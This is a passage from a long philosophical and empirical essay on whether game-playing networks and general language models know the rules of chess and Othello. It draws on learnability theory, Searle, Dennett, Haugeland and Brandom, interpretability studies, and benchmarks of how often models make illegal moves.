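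Walker and Lyons also describe earlier benchmarks. Toshniwal and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers trained on move lists predicted legal moves. Cooper (2025) asked general language models for the final position, as did Harang and colleagues (2025), who scored each answer by comparing the moves it allowed with those the true position allowed. Asking for the position, like testing MuZero's decoded boards, shows whether a network can update the board after a legal move, but not whether it knows which moves are legal.

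### What examples alone can teach

Perhaps these networks only need more games. In mathematical results about what any learner could work out from legal examples, playing legally and knowing all the rules are very different tasks.

Suppose a learner knows she is watching either ordinary chess or a version without castling. She sees only legal games, and so far nobody has castled. She can't conclude that castling is illegal, since the next game might include it. But if she never castles, her moves will be legal in both versions. Avoiding castling will never leave her without a legal move, because whenever she could castle, she could also move the king one square in the same direction. She can therefore play legally without knowing which rules are in force.

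Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Language Generation in the Limit*. An adversary picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from any finite or countably infinite list and reveals its strings one at a time. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that even for some fairly simple lists, no learner can always eventually identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a learner can still, after finitely many examples, produce only new strings that belong to the language. They extend the result to a learner that must complete prompts from the adversary, which is closer to a game, where the opponent chooses half the moves.

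The method achieves this by giving up breadth. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) says that the method ends up generating from "an increasingly small subset of the language". The chess equivalent is a player who never breaks the rules but uses fewer and fewer of the legal moves. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every method must give up breadth in this way.

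Balogh and Jelasity cite these results to explain why they test models only for soundness. They say that a model that is both sound and complete, allowing all the legal moves and no others, cannot be learned from samples. This is too strong for chess, because every game ends and the set of legal games is therefore finite. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that Gold's learner can identify a language when every candidate is finite. This helps little in practice, because the obvious method is to wait until every legal game has appeared.

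The possibility result also has little bearing on these networks. It assumes infinite languages and a learner that can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list. Training only adjusts a network's weights, and it is not guaranteed to find a sound solution where one exists.

Gold's result doesn't explain all 24 failures either, because it concerns learners that see only legal examples. Half of the models were trained to give every legal move equal probability, so their training targets also identified the illegal moves in each position. These models still failed, though usually later than the others.

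### The comparison with people

A defender of the models could say these tests are unfair. The strongest opponent calculates how the model would respond to each move the opponent could make, which no one can do against a human player. An opponent that could might well lead a tired grandmaster to overlook a check. In setting penalties for illegal moves, FIDE assumes that people who know the rules sometimes break them.

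This is a good reason not to require soundness of anyone who knows the rules, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the models' errors. Noise or a shortage of time makes it harder for people to apply the rules they know. The opponents in these experiments only choose which legal position the model faces, and don't interfere with its processing. Even random moves were enough to defeat the Lichess model in half its games after a long random opening. A person who knows how the pieces move can usually find a legal move in a silly position if she has time to look.

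The defender could reply that a network never has time to look. It does a fixed amount of calculation for each move, so it is always playing at the speed of a player with seconds left on the clock. If that is the trouble, more calculation should help, and this is something researchers can test. Several other patterns would also help to separate slips from a mistaken rule:

| What to check | If the error is a slip | If the rule is different |
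|---|---|---|
| The same position, reached by other moves | The error often disappears | The error returns |
| Simple positions that involve the same rule | Errors are rare | Errors are about as common |
| More time or calculation | Errors become rarer | Little changes |
| A second look at the move | The player rejects it | The player accepts it |

A network that always chooses its most probable move will repeat any error exactly if it plays the same game again, so the experimenter has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the moves or a pawn on the far side of the board. If the errors come and go with such changes and more calculation doesn't help, the network probably has a collection of partial rules that don't cover every case, rather than the right rule or a different one.

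The evidence suggests that the chess models have gaps in their knowledge of the rules, rather than that they follow different rules. Their errors become much more common in unfamiliar positions and tend to involve particular pieces, and nobody has found a simple alternative rule that predicts them. Balogh and Jelasity let the models choose at random among the four most probable options at each step. The strongest opponent still did well against them, although it was designed for models that always choose the most probable option. They conclude that this opponent finds whole regions where the model's knowledge has gaps, not just one-off errors.

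The Othello network trained on random games is a better candidate for real competence with occasional slips, because it treated different records of the same board alike and coped with detours. But the harshest detours used the moves that the network rated least likely, and Balogh and Jelasity found that this strategy was generally no more effective than random play against their chess models, so the Othello network has passed a fairly weak test. An opponent that searched directly for the network's illegal moves might find many more.

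## Understanding a game and being bound by its rules

Suppose a chess program never makes an illegal move against any opponent, and researchers find a single component inside it for each rule. Many philosophers would still hesitate to say that it knows the rules of chess. Some would object that it moves symbols around without understanding that they have anything to do with chess. Others would say that the program has nothing at stake if somebody breaks a rule, so the rules don't bind it as they bind a player.

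### Searle's chess room

In *I Married a Computer*, a 1999 review in The New York Review of Books of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, John Searle argued that only Garry Kasparov had literally been playing chess when IBM's Deep Blue beat him, then the world champion, in 1997. Searle suspected that most people thought much the same sort of thing had gone on inside both players. He accepted that the machine was powerful. It could examine 200 million positions a second, and IBM's experts claimed that it scored them on about 8,000 factors. But he argued that the programmers had chosen symbols to stand for pieces and moves, and that the computer could have processed the same symbols if they had stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

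To support this, Searle adapted his Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. In the original, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a program that tells him which symbols to hand back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. In the chess version, the man has never learned chess. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks up what to do in a book and passes back more symbols. If the book is good enough he wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess. The argument runs as follows:

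1. The man carries out a program that plays winning chess.
2. He doesn't understand chess.
3. So carrying out the program is not enough to give him an understanding of chess.
4. When a computer runs the program, the program gives it nothing that it didn't also give the man.
5. So no computer understands chess solely because it runs such a program.

The conclusion applies to programs, not to machines in general. Searle regards the brain as a machine and accepts that an artificial machine could, in principle, duplicate its power to cause consciousness. But he thinks using a neural network doesn't change the conclusion, because a machine that manipulates symbols can carry out any calculation that a network can. The man could work through all of Othello-GPT's multiplications on paper without learning that they had anything to do with Othello.

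Kurzweil rejected the fourth step in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that the man is only the central processing unit, a small part of a system that also includes the program and the billions of notes he would have to make while following it. The system can understand something the man does not, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Searle answered that the man does not understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings, and that the whole computer has no way either.

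That answer does little to persuade anyone who accepts the systems reply, since the dispute is about what the whole can do. Kurzweil's comparison with neurons is also limited, because it shows that a whole may understand when its parts don't, but not that this particular whole does. In his 1980 paper, Searle tried to remove the difference between part and whole by having the man memorise the book and do everything in his head. The man would then contain the whole system and still couldn't say what the symbols meant.

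The argument seems weaker for chess than for Chinese. The Chinese word for "horse" refers to horses, which are outside the room, and the man can't learn what a horse is by matching characters. A chess knight has no such life outside the game. A piece is a knight because of where it starts and what the rules let it do, and people can play with carved wood, by post, or blindfold with no pieces at all. Suppose that the book has the man keep a list of which symbol is where and update it after every move. The symbols on his list are then related to one another as the pieces are, and one could argue that he has been playing chess in an unfamiliar notation. (If the book is only a table like Block's, he keeps no such list.)

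He would still not know something important, namely that he is playing a game, that the people outside include an opponent, and that he is supposed to be trying to win. Michael Dummett similarly argued in his 1959 paper "Truth" that someone could describe every legal move and say which final positions count as wins, yet leave out that the players aim to win. So the second step of Searle's argument is plausible for chess mainly because the man doesn't know what the activity is. It is less plausible that he lacks access to the meanings of the chess symbols, because those meanings may consist of little more than what is already on his list.

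### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett objected to Searle's reasoning more generally. Searle had argued elsewhere from the premises that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that form alone is not enough for content. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett claimed to have shown in 1987 that all three are false when read as the argument requires. The argument relies most on the third. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists it, in the form "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", as one of the two key claims in Searle's original presentation.

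Dennett himself holds that such machines have "competence without comprehension", a phrase he develops in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound. Alan Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett also considers lifts, which once had human operators who followed a book of rules and had to understand the rules to apply them. Engineers later built the rules into automatic controls, which do the same job without any understanding.

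Searle could agree with Dennett up to this point. A move generator is competent in the way the lift's controls are, and neither would say it comprehends chess. They disagree about what would have to be added. For Dennett, comprehension comes in degrees and is itself made up of competences. A programmer could extend an engine to object to an illegal move, then to explain the rule, work out what would follow from changing it, and correct a beginner. If the engine could do enough of this, Dennett would see no further question about whether it really understood. Searle would say that the man in the room could do all of it from a longer book without understanding any more than before.

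Dennett's view has the advantage that people can test for each of these abilities. He doesn't specify how many are enough, but that may not be a serious fault, since he thinks comprehension comes in degrees. His view also separates knowledge from comprehension more than one might expect. He was willing to say that a chess computer knows that a line of play would lose it a rook. If he was right about that, and also right that such machines don't comprehend what they do, then a program could know a good deal about what the rules allow without understanding the game.

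### Grading understanding by mechanism

Researchers can now look for understanding in a network's internal activity as well as in its abilities. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers, each with its own kind of mechanism:

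- Conceptual understanding. The network has a feature, usually a direction in its internal activity, that responds to many different appearances of the same thing. One language model had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
- State-of-the-world understanding. The network connects its features into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. This understanding is dynamic if the network also keeps track of facts as they change.
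- Principled understanding. The network no longer relies on stored cases, because it has a compact circuit that works out the answer to any case.

Their clearest example of principled understanding is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, where totals start again from zero at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right too. Researchers who analysed its workings found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles on a circle and add them by combining their rotations, which wrap round at 113 automatically.

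Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT in the middle tier, as a case of dynamic understanding. They consider a sceptic who compares it to a climate model. An expert can find jet streams in the behaviour of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. The sceptic suggests that researchers may find the board in Othello-GPT in the same way.

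They have three replies. First, linear probes can read the board, so the network keeps it in a simple and orderly form. Second, the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, and Beckmann and Queloz's two-dimensional plot of the directions roughly reproduced the board's grid. Third, editing the represented board changes the predicted moves.

The reply about edits is much the best of these. An orderly arrangement could be a by-product of something else, and Li and colleagues had found a fainter and more jumbled grid even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, so the method may produce part of the pattern by itself. The climate model is different from Othello-GPT if nobody can change its weather by editing a jet stream in it. (If somebody could, the sceptic's example would lose some of its force.)

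The middle tier, though, concerns the board and not the rules. The flanking rule unifies the legal moves in Othello, so a network that understood it would belong in the top tier. Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that Othello-GPT has reached that tier. They describe the network as a mixture that includes local rules of thumb and "clock neurons" that favour certain moves late in the game. They find similar mixtures in large language models, where sound and shallow mechanisms work in parallel, and conclude that even wide success doesn't justify trusting such models the way people trust someone who understands.

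Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives conditions in place of tiers. A system understands some property of a target to the extent that:

- it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
- the model tracks the property without memorising it;
- stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the target;
- the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

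In Othello, the properties are the state of the board and the set of legal moves, and one of the bridge principles is the convention that each input symbol stands for a square. Freeborn doesn't require the network to interpret its own symbols, though Searle would. He takes the system to be the network and the fixed procedures that connect it to the game, but not researchers' probes, because the network runs without them. Similarly, he allows that the system that understands Chinese might be the room with the man in it.

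One can test the condition about memorising by changing something that shouldn't affect the property and checking whether the predictions stay right. In a board game, for example, one can reach the same board by different moves. The Othello network trained on random games did very well when Vafa and colleagues tried this. Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game and of the state of the board. But he thinks that networks in general have a "fractured" understanding, made up of fragments that are each reliable in their own region but largely unrelated to one another. These views are consistent because, on his account, understanding comes in degrees, and a patchwork of true local rules falls between a list of memorised games and a single principle.

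His conclusion about the board has better support than his conclusion about the game, since the evidence about legality points to many separate detectors.

Searle would deny that either account describes understanding. In his view, the symbols stand for squares because people use them that way, and saying that a convention is part of the system puts the observer's interpretation into the machine. Freeborn doesn't try to refute this. He says that he isn't analysing the ordinary concept of understanding, and he assumes that the physical roles of internal states can be enough to make them about something. The experiments give no reason to accept this assumption, since Searle could accept all of their results.

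Even a critic with no sympathy for Searle might think these conditions are too weak. A conventional chess engine meets Freeborn's conditions more fully than Othello-GPT does, because it stores the board, derives the legal moves from it and hasn't memorised any games. The knight program with eight offsets seems to meet them too, for the property of where a knight can go. Freeborn could accept this and say that such a program understands very little. But neither account requires a system to grasp what a game is for. The best-studied version of Othello-GPT was trained on random games, in which no player is trying to win, so a network could learn everything in them and still lack what Dummett thought a list of the moves leaves out.

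### Rules that create a game

Some rules regulate things that people could do without them, as table manners regulate eating. In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle contrasted such rules with constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. They typically make one thing count as another in a certain context. In a game of chess, moving the king two squares towards a rook and putting the rook on the other side of it counts as castling. Without the rules, someone could still slide two pieces of wood across a board in the same way, but nobody could castle or give checkmate.

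Searle's review of Kurzweil lists football games alongside money and marriage as things that exist only because of conscious agents, unlike molecules and mountains, which would exist whatever anyone thought. So even on his view, Deep Blue in a sense made chess moves, because Kasparov, the arbiter and the audience counted its output as moves, but he denies that Deep Blue itself counted it as moves.

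Constitutive rules raise a puzzle about illegal moves. If the rules define what a knight's move is, then someone who pushes a knight two squares straight ahead has, as far as chess is concerned, made no knight's move at all, rather than a poor one. Yet illegal moves occur in real games, and nobody concludes that the players weren't playing chess. FIDE's Laws deal with this by requiring the players to go back to the position before the illegal move, so the move doesn't become part of the game if the players follow the Laws.

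### Haugeland on what must not stand

John Haugeland built an account of rule-following on this feature of games. Nearly twenty years earlier, he had written that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". His essay "Truth and Rule-Following", in *Having Thought* (1998), explains why that might matter even to something as dry as moving a knight. Applied to chess, and somewhat simplified, the argument is this:

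1. A piece is a knight, and a change of position is a knight's move, only within a game that keeps to the rules of chess.
2. If players let just anything pass as a knight's move, the rules would exclude nothing, and there would be no knights on the board.
3. So players must be able to notice when something that appears to have happened is contrary to the rules.
4. Noticing is not enough, because a player who noticed an illegal move and let it pass would be letting the game lapse.
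5. So players must refuse to let illegal moves stand, and this takes a commitment to the game.

In the third step, a player has to recognise pieces and squares and also tell whether what she has recognised is allowed. These two skills have to be partly independent. If she automatically read every illegal move as the nearest legal one, she could never catch a violation.

The commitment in the last step is the player's own determination to keep the game going as chess. It differs from a promise to her opponent, because the opponent could release her from a promise. When something seems to break the rules, she can check whether she misread the board or have the move taken back. If nothing works, she has to give the game up. Haugeland's larger subject was science. He thought researchers have a similar commitment, so a scientist who gets a result that her theory rules out can't just write it down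 and carry on.

Haugeland could argue that this requires commitment, and not just a reliable tendency to reject illegal moves, because a tendency may be faulty. If an engine has a bug that makes it reject legal castling, it will keep rejecting it forever. A committed player cares whether she is right about the rules, so she has a reason to doubt her own rejection when others protest. This difference is real, but it might be a difference in what the player can do, namely check and correct her own judgments. If so, one could build that ability into a program without settling whether the program cared about anything.

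### Brandom on treating moves as correct

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom also argues that following a rule takes more than behaving regularly, because a record of behaviour doesn't show which departures would be mistakes, just as a record of legal moves doesn't distinguish W from Q. He also rejects the idea that every rule is a statement that people apply, because, as Ryle had argued, they would need further rules for applying it. He looks instead at how people treat one another to find what else rule-following requires.

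Brandom proposes instead that people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect before anyone states a rule. He imagines a community without language in which anyone who wants to enter a certain hut has to show a leaf from a certain tree. The others beat anyone who goes in without one, and so treat the entry as incorrect, although nobody has ever stated the rule. A punishment can also change the offender's standing within the practice, for example by taking away the right to attend a festival. Chess has punishments of this sort, such as giving a player extra time on the clock when her opponent makes an illegal move.

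Treating something as correct or incorrect also differs from responding to it reliably. Iron rusts when it is wet, and a trained parrot can say "red" when it sees something red. According to Brandom, neither the iron nor the parrot applies a concept, because they don't take anything to follow from their responses. A person who calls something red is committed to its being coloured and can't also call it green. Likewise, treating a knight's move as illegal means accepting that the knight is still where it was, that the other player needn't answer the move, and that the player who made it has to make another.

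The difference between Brandom and Haugeland matters most for a program that plays alone. On Brandom's view, rules bind a player because the participants keep track of what each is committed and entitled to do. Haugeland thought that agreement within a community could not fully explain why rules bind, particularly in science, where everyone may agree and be wrong. MuZero's games against itself are not a practice in Brandom's sense. Two copies of the program alternate moves, but neither holds the other to the rules, because the mask removes illegal moves before the other copy could respond to them.

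### An engine, a network and a child

If a chess engine rejects an illegal move, prints "illegal move" and waits for another, it passes Ryle's protest test. Haugeland would probably compare it to a vending machine that returns a foreign coin. The engine compares the move with a list and has only one response to a mismatch. It can't wonder whether it has lost track of the board or give up the game because its opponent keeps cheating.

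A programmer could add some of this by having the engine rebuild the board from the record before it objects, then claim extra time on its own clock after a first offence and a win after a second, as FIDE's Laws normally allow. The engine would then do much of what Brandom describes, since its verdict on a move would affect what each player may do next. But Brandom's players are also bound by the score they keep, and others would still have no way to hold the engine responsible. If the arbiter rules that the engine is wrong, a person has to change the code.

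Othello-GPT is further from meeting either demand. If its opponent puts a disc on an occupied square, the network produces probabilities for the next move as usual. Researchers can find signs of the violation in its activity, but the network has no output for refusing the move. This alone isn't conclusive, because two people who overlook an illegal move also play on. But if a bystander points out the mistake, the people go back, argue, or agree to ignore it because the game is nearly over. A bystander can't point it out to Othello-GPT, because the network accepts only moves as input.

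The network's own moves can still be incorrect. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar requirement for concepts, that someone who has a concept must be able to apply it wrongly. They describe two accounts of what this takes. On one, it is enough that other people can assess the application. On the other, an internal state must have the function of representing something, and training can give it that function because training is a form of selection. They think language models meet the requirement on either account. But both accounts explain how a system can make a mistake, and as Sellars noted, a late clock is wrong whether or not it can correct itself. Haugeland and Brandom also require that the system be able to treat something as a mistake.

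The last case is a four-year-old who has learned to move the pieces by copying her sister and moves them correctly every time. She doesn't know that the game ends or that anybody wins, and she would carry on happily if her sister moved a rook diagonally. Most people would say she knows how the pieces move but doesn't yet know how to play chess. For Haugeland, she isn't playing chess at all. Brandom could judge her more generously, because her family already treats her moves as right or wrong and expects her to learn to do the same, much as adults treat a baby's first sounds as words.

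A child who protests when her sister moves a rook diagonally has started to treat the rules as binding, though she may not know that anyone is trying to win. An adult may understand what winning is and cheat to achieve it. So understanding a game and being committed to its rules are separate, and a program could have one without the other.

### Whether these are demands on knowledge

A historian might reconstruct the rules of a game that nobody has played for a thousand years. She can say which moves were legal and spot an error in an old record, but she has never played and doesn't want to. It would be very odd to say that she doesn't know the rules. The cheat also has to know them to cheat well. Haugeland could reply that there are rules for the historian to know only because people once insisted on them, and that may be true. But that would make commitment necessary for the game to exist,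 not for each person to know its rules. On this evidence, commitment is part of playing a game and of following its rules in the fullest sense, but a person can know the rules without it.

Understanding the point of a game also seems to require more than knowing its rules. People can learn what the rules of cricket permit and prohibit and still find the game incomprehensible, because they are missing something other than a rule.

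Part of the normative demand does bear on knowledge, however, because knowing a rule as a rule requires distinguishing moves that are forbidden from moves that never happen. A visitor who watches thousands of games could learn to predict exactly where a knight might go next and still think that knights move like that by nature, as planets move in ellipses. He would know a regularity but not the rule, because he would have no idea that a player who moved a knight differently was doing something wrong. The historian has that idea, although she isn't committed to following the rule.

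An example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests how to look for this distinction in a program. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the detective has made a mistake and should correct his list. If the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping, and he can't fix it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine".

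A sequence model in training is in the detective's position. If the game records contain knights that jump straight ahead, training raises the probability the model gives such moves, whether they come from a variant of chess or from careless typing. A conventional engine is more like a shopper who can never change the list. Someone who knows the rules can keep her list or revise it, depending on whether she thinks the players have made a mistake or are playing a different game. An experimenter could test whether a program that learns from records has this ability by mixing a few illegal moves into its training games. If the program knew the rules as rules, it would still predict that careless players sometimes make such moves, but it would keep those predictions separate from its judgment of which moves are allowed.

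## From game programs to general AI systems

The networks trained only on lists of moves can't state a rule of chess, because they can produce only moves. General language models can usually explain what a player in check has to do, but they can still ignore a check when they choose a move. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, describe a position in which White is in check. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, captured with a knight, but neither move dealt with the check.

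### How often general models break the rules

Pleiss and colleagues gave several language models 1,500 chess positions, in three sets of 500. The positions in the familiar set had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second set, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that was in the database. For the third, it put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The models received each position as a line of text in FEN, a standard notation that lists the pieces row by row. They had one attempt and no list of legal moves. The table gives the share of answers that were not legal moves:

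| Model and setting | Tested | Familiar openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | autumn 2025 | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | autumn 2025 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | autumn 2025 | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | March 2026 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | March 2026 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |

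Small differences between the rows mean little. The rates for the GPT models come from moves written as two squares, and the other rates come from moves in standard chess notation. GPT-5 did slightly worse in standard notation. Claude's rate for random placements is also partly due to the test's length limit. In 200 of those 500 answers, Claude started reasoning in ordinary text, against its instructions, and was cut off at the limit. Without those answers, its rate was 54.3%.

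On the lowest settings, the models tested in 2026 did somewhat better than GPT-5 on positions that a game could reach, but still failed on more than half of the random placements. The setting affected the results more than the year did. A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, and when GPT-5 did so, it made no illegal moves in the thousand positions that came from legal play. On the lowest settings, the models had little chance to work anything out because the required format put the move before the explanation.

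More recent models play much better chess when they have time to reason. In *LANGUAGE MODELS THAT PLAY CHESS AND EXPLAIN THEIR MOVES*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro high reasoning budgets and had each play 32 full games against chess engines. They estimated the models' ratings at 2071 and 2201 on the Lichess website's scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730. Ratings measure playing strength rather than legality, but a model that often broke the rules would struggle to reach such a rating unless the organisers let it replace illegal moves.

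Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence that the models fail to generalise. The rules are the same in every position, so someone who has internalised them should become slower on a strange board but no less accurate. They cite an experiment in which both expert and novice chess players detected checks with an error rate below 1%, even in an unfamiliar notation.

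Much of the effect, however, comes from the rule that a player in check must get out of it. The side to move was in check in 54% of the random placements, against 0.4% of the familiar openings. Positions with a check produced between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on random placements. When nobody was in check, illegal moves still became more common on stranger boards, but by less. GPT-4o's rate in positions without check rose from 33% after random moves to 52% on random placements. So the models had trouble both with unfamiliar boards and with noticing or answering a check, and the random placements combined the two problems.

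The comparison with people is also uncertain. No person has attempted these positions, detecting checks was a much simpler task than choosing a move, and people normally see a board. A fairer comparison would give a chess player the line of text and forbid her to draw the position or think for long. She might well overlook a check from a distant bishop. With pencil and paper she would overlook very few, so GPT-5's 12.4% with moderate reasoning is harder to excuse than the much higher rates without reasoning.

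GPT-5 made fewer errors when it calculated more, as we would expect if they were slips, but the remaining errors were not spread evenly. With moderate reasoning, it made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random placements in which it was in check, and it must have made hardly any in the others. A player who knew the rule about check perfectly but occasionally slipped might show the same pattern if checks were hard to see in FEN, so this doesn't settle whether GPT-5 had trouble with the rule or with reading the board.

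### Lists, second chances and rules in the prompt

Other tests give the models more help, which changes what an illegal move means. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested over 50 models in full games and let them ask for the legal moves. Only the most powerful reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. A related leaderboard, *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, counts a model's mistakes per thousand moves, including illegal moves it makes after being given the list of legal ones. A model that picks a move that isn't on the list has failed to follow an instruction, whether or not it knows chess.

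*LUDOBENCH* (2026) gives models the rules of Ludo, a race game in which players throw a die to move their pieces, but not a list of the legal moves. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made illegal moves less than 1% of the time, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, made them about 40% of the time. As in chess, the failures clustered around particular rules. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves only 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when a throw would carry a piece past the finish. Even Qwen-2.5-7B made no illegal moves when it had thrown a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already in play. An average over all situations can therefore hide that a model follows most of the rules but often breaks one.

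A model produces legal moves more often when it gets more than one attempt. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested RedPajama 3B, a general model with 3 billion weights, on positions from checkmate puzzles. The model gave a legal move 19.3% of the time with one attempt and at least one legal move 50.8% of the time with ten. Tang then added a program that rejected illegal and weak moves and told the model why, and the rate rose to 95.3%. The checking program helps make the moves legal, much as MuZero's mask does. The feedback does seem to help the model, since ten attempts without it succeeded far less often, but the 95.3% doesn't show that RedPajama knows the rules.

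Small changes of wording can matter as much. Tang told two similar models how many moves it would take to give checkmate, which has no bearing on which moves are legal. RedPajama's rate of legal moves fell from 19.3% to 3.1%, while OpenLLaMA's rose from 5.5% to 20.0%.

Because of such differences, a report that a language model "can" or "can't" play legally is hard to interpret unless it gives the test conditions. The Spectator said that the play in one set of games between language models was woeful, but that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. That is an achievement for programs that nobody designed to play chess, though a child who has finished a beginners' course would be expected to do better.

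### Rules without play and play without rules

Tang also trained a model called KinGPT, which has 25 million weights and learned only from chess positions paired with the best move. It can't use language, so it can't state a rule. Its best version gave a legal move in 99.5% of the puzzle positions and the correct move in 84.6%. ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion weights whose training included chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites, gave a legal move in 83.7% and the correct move in 27.9%. KinGPT also beat C1-4B, a 4-billion-weight model designed to explain its moves, on puzzles with 20 themes.

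The ChessGPT paper cites its model's success at finding checkmate in one move as an example of the model's capacity to comprehend and apply the rules. Tang replies that pattern-matching explains most such results. KinGPT shows that a high score on puzzles doesn't require the broad knowledge of chess that readers might attribute to a model that talks about the game. It is weaker evidence about what produces the score. KinGPT was trained on over 13 million puzzle positions and tested on new puzzles of the same sort, but nobody has looked inside it to see whether it applies something like the rules. A version trained only on positions from games between chess engines gave a legal move in 28.3% of the puzzle positions. Tang attributes this to the kind of position in the training data, but that version also had fewer than 55,000 positions to learn from, which could explain the result equally well.

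KinGPT and the general models together form what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. If one patient can speak but not understand speech, and another can understand speech but not speak, the two abilities probably depend on partly separate mechanisms. Similarly, the general models can state the rules of chess without keeping to them, while KinGPT can keep to the rules but can't state them. Because these are different systems, the comparison shows only that neither ability guarantees the other. It doesn't show that a single language model uses separate mechanisms to talk about chess and to play it.

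*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) provides some evidence about single models. In its tests, GPT-4.1-mini and Kimi-K2 gave legal moves about half the time, while several open models often gave illegal or unreadable moves along with fluent explanations. Asking the models to calculate or teach made the explanations much longer but didn't consistently increase the share of legal moves. If the explanations had guided the choice of move, more detail would probably have helped at least a little.

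In a closer comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to a strong chess network and trained it to answer questions such as which legal moves a certain piece has. It answered about 99% of such questions correctly for the current position and 96% for positions up to eight moves later. When they then trained it to recommend a move and explain it, some of its recommendations were illegal. The researchers attribute this to a weak teacher and a small set of examples. The model may also have lost some of its ability to list legal moves during the later training. Even so, the ability to list legal moves evidently didn't ensure that the model recommended one.

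### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, made much of illegal moves in a 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. By a world model he means a stable internal record of some part of the world that a system can keep up to date, such as the board that a conventional chess program stores. His argument about chess goes roughly like this:

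1. Language models have read the rules of chess many times, along with a huge number of games.
2. They can state the rules.
3. They nevertheless make illegal moves.
4. A system with a stable model of the board and the rules would not make them.
5. So language models have not formed such a model, even under very favourable conditions.

The fourth step is doubtful, since some of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks made illegal moves even though a probe could read the board in them almost perfectly. Marcus could answer that a record isn't a world model in his sense if the system doesn't reliably use it. That is reasonable, but then his conclusion means little more than that the models don't play legally.

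Whether the third step holds depends on the model and the setting. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in a thousand positions that could have come from a game, which is hard to explain if it had no usable model of the board. Marcus would probably point to the positions with randomly placed pieces, where the same model failed about one time in eight. His definition requires a stable model, and a model of chess that breaks down when the pieces are in odd places is not very stable. The evidence supports a weaker claim than his, that reading the rules and millions of games doesn't by itself give a language model a grasp of chess that works in every position, and that reasoning at length makes up for much of this but not all of it.

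### What an exam can assume

Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan explain why correct answers about rules can mislead in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). An examiner can't ask about every case of a concept. She asks a few questions and assumes that anyone who gets them right has understood. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Let F be the set of all the ways in which people interpret some concept, and f* the correct one. A set of questions K is a "keystone" if

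any f in F that gives the same answers as f* to the questions in K is f* itself.

Someone who answers every question in K correctly must then understand the concept, provided that her interpretation is in F. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, it can answer those questions correctly without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

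Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. They then had to recognise examples, produce their own, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. On a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than guessing, their error rate averaged 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. One model correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

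The exam is less reliable for language models than for people. A chess teacher who hears a pupil state the castling rule correctly can be fairly sure that the pupil will recognise a king in check, because people who can do one but not the other are rare, but she would have to check this separately with a language model. Defenders of the models have some good replies, though none of them removes this problem. Most of the models tested answer without reasoning first, and the chess results suggest that this makes a large difference. People also define things correctly and then misapply them. And the set F is an assumption about people, which the experiments on language models don't test.

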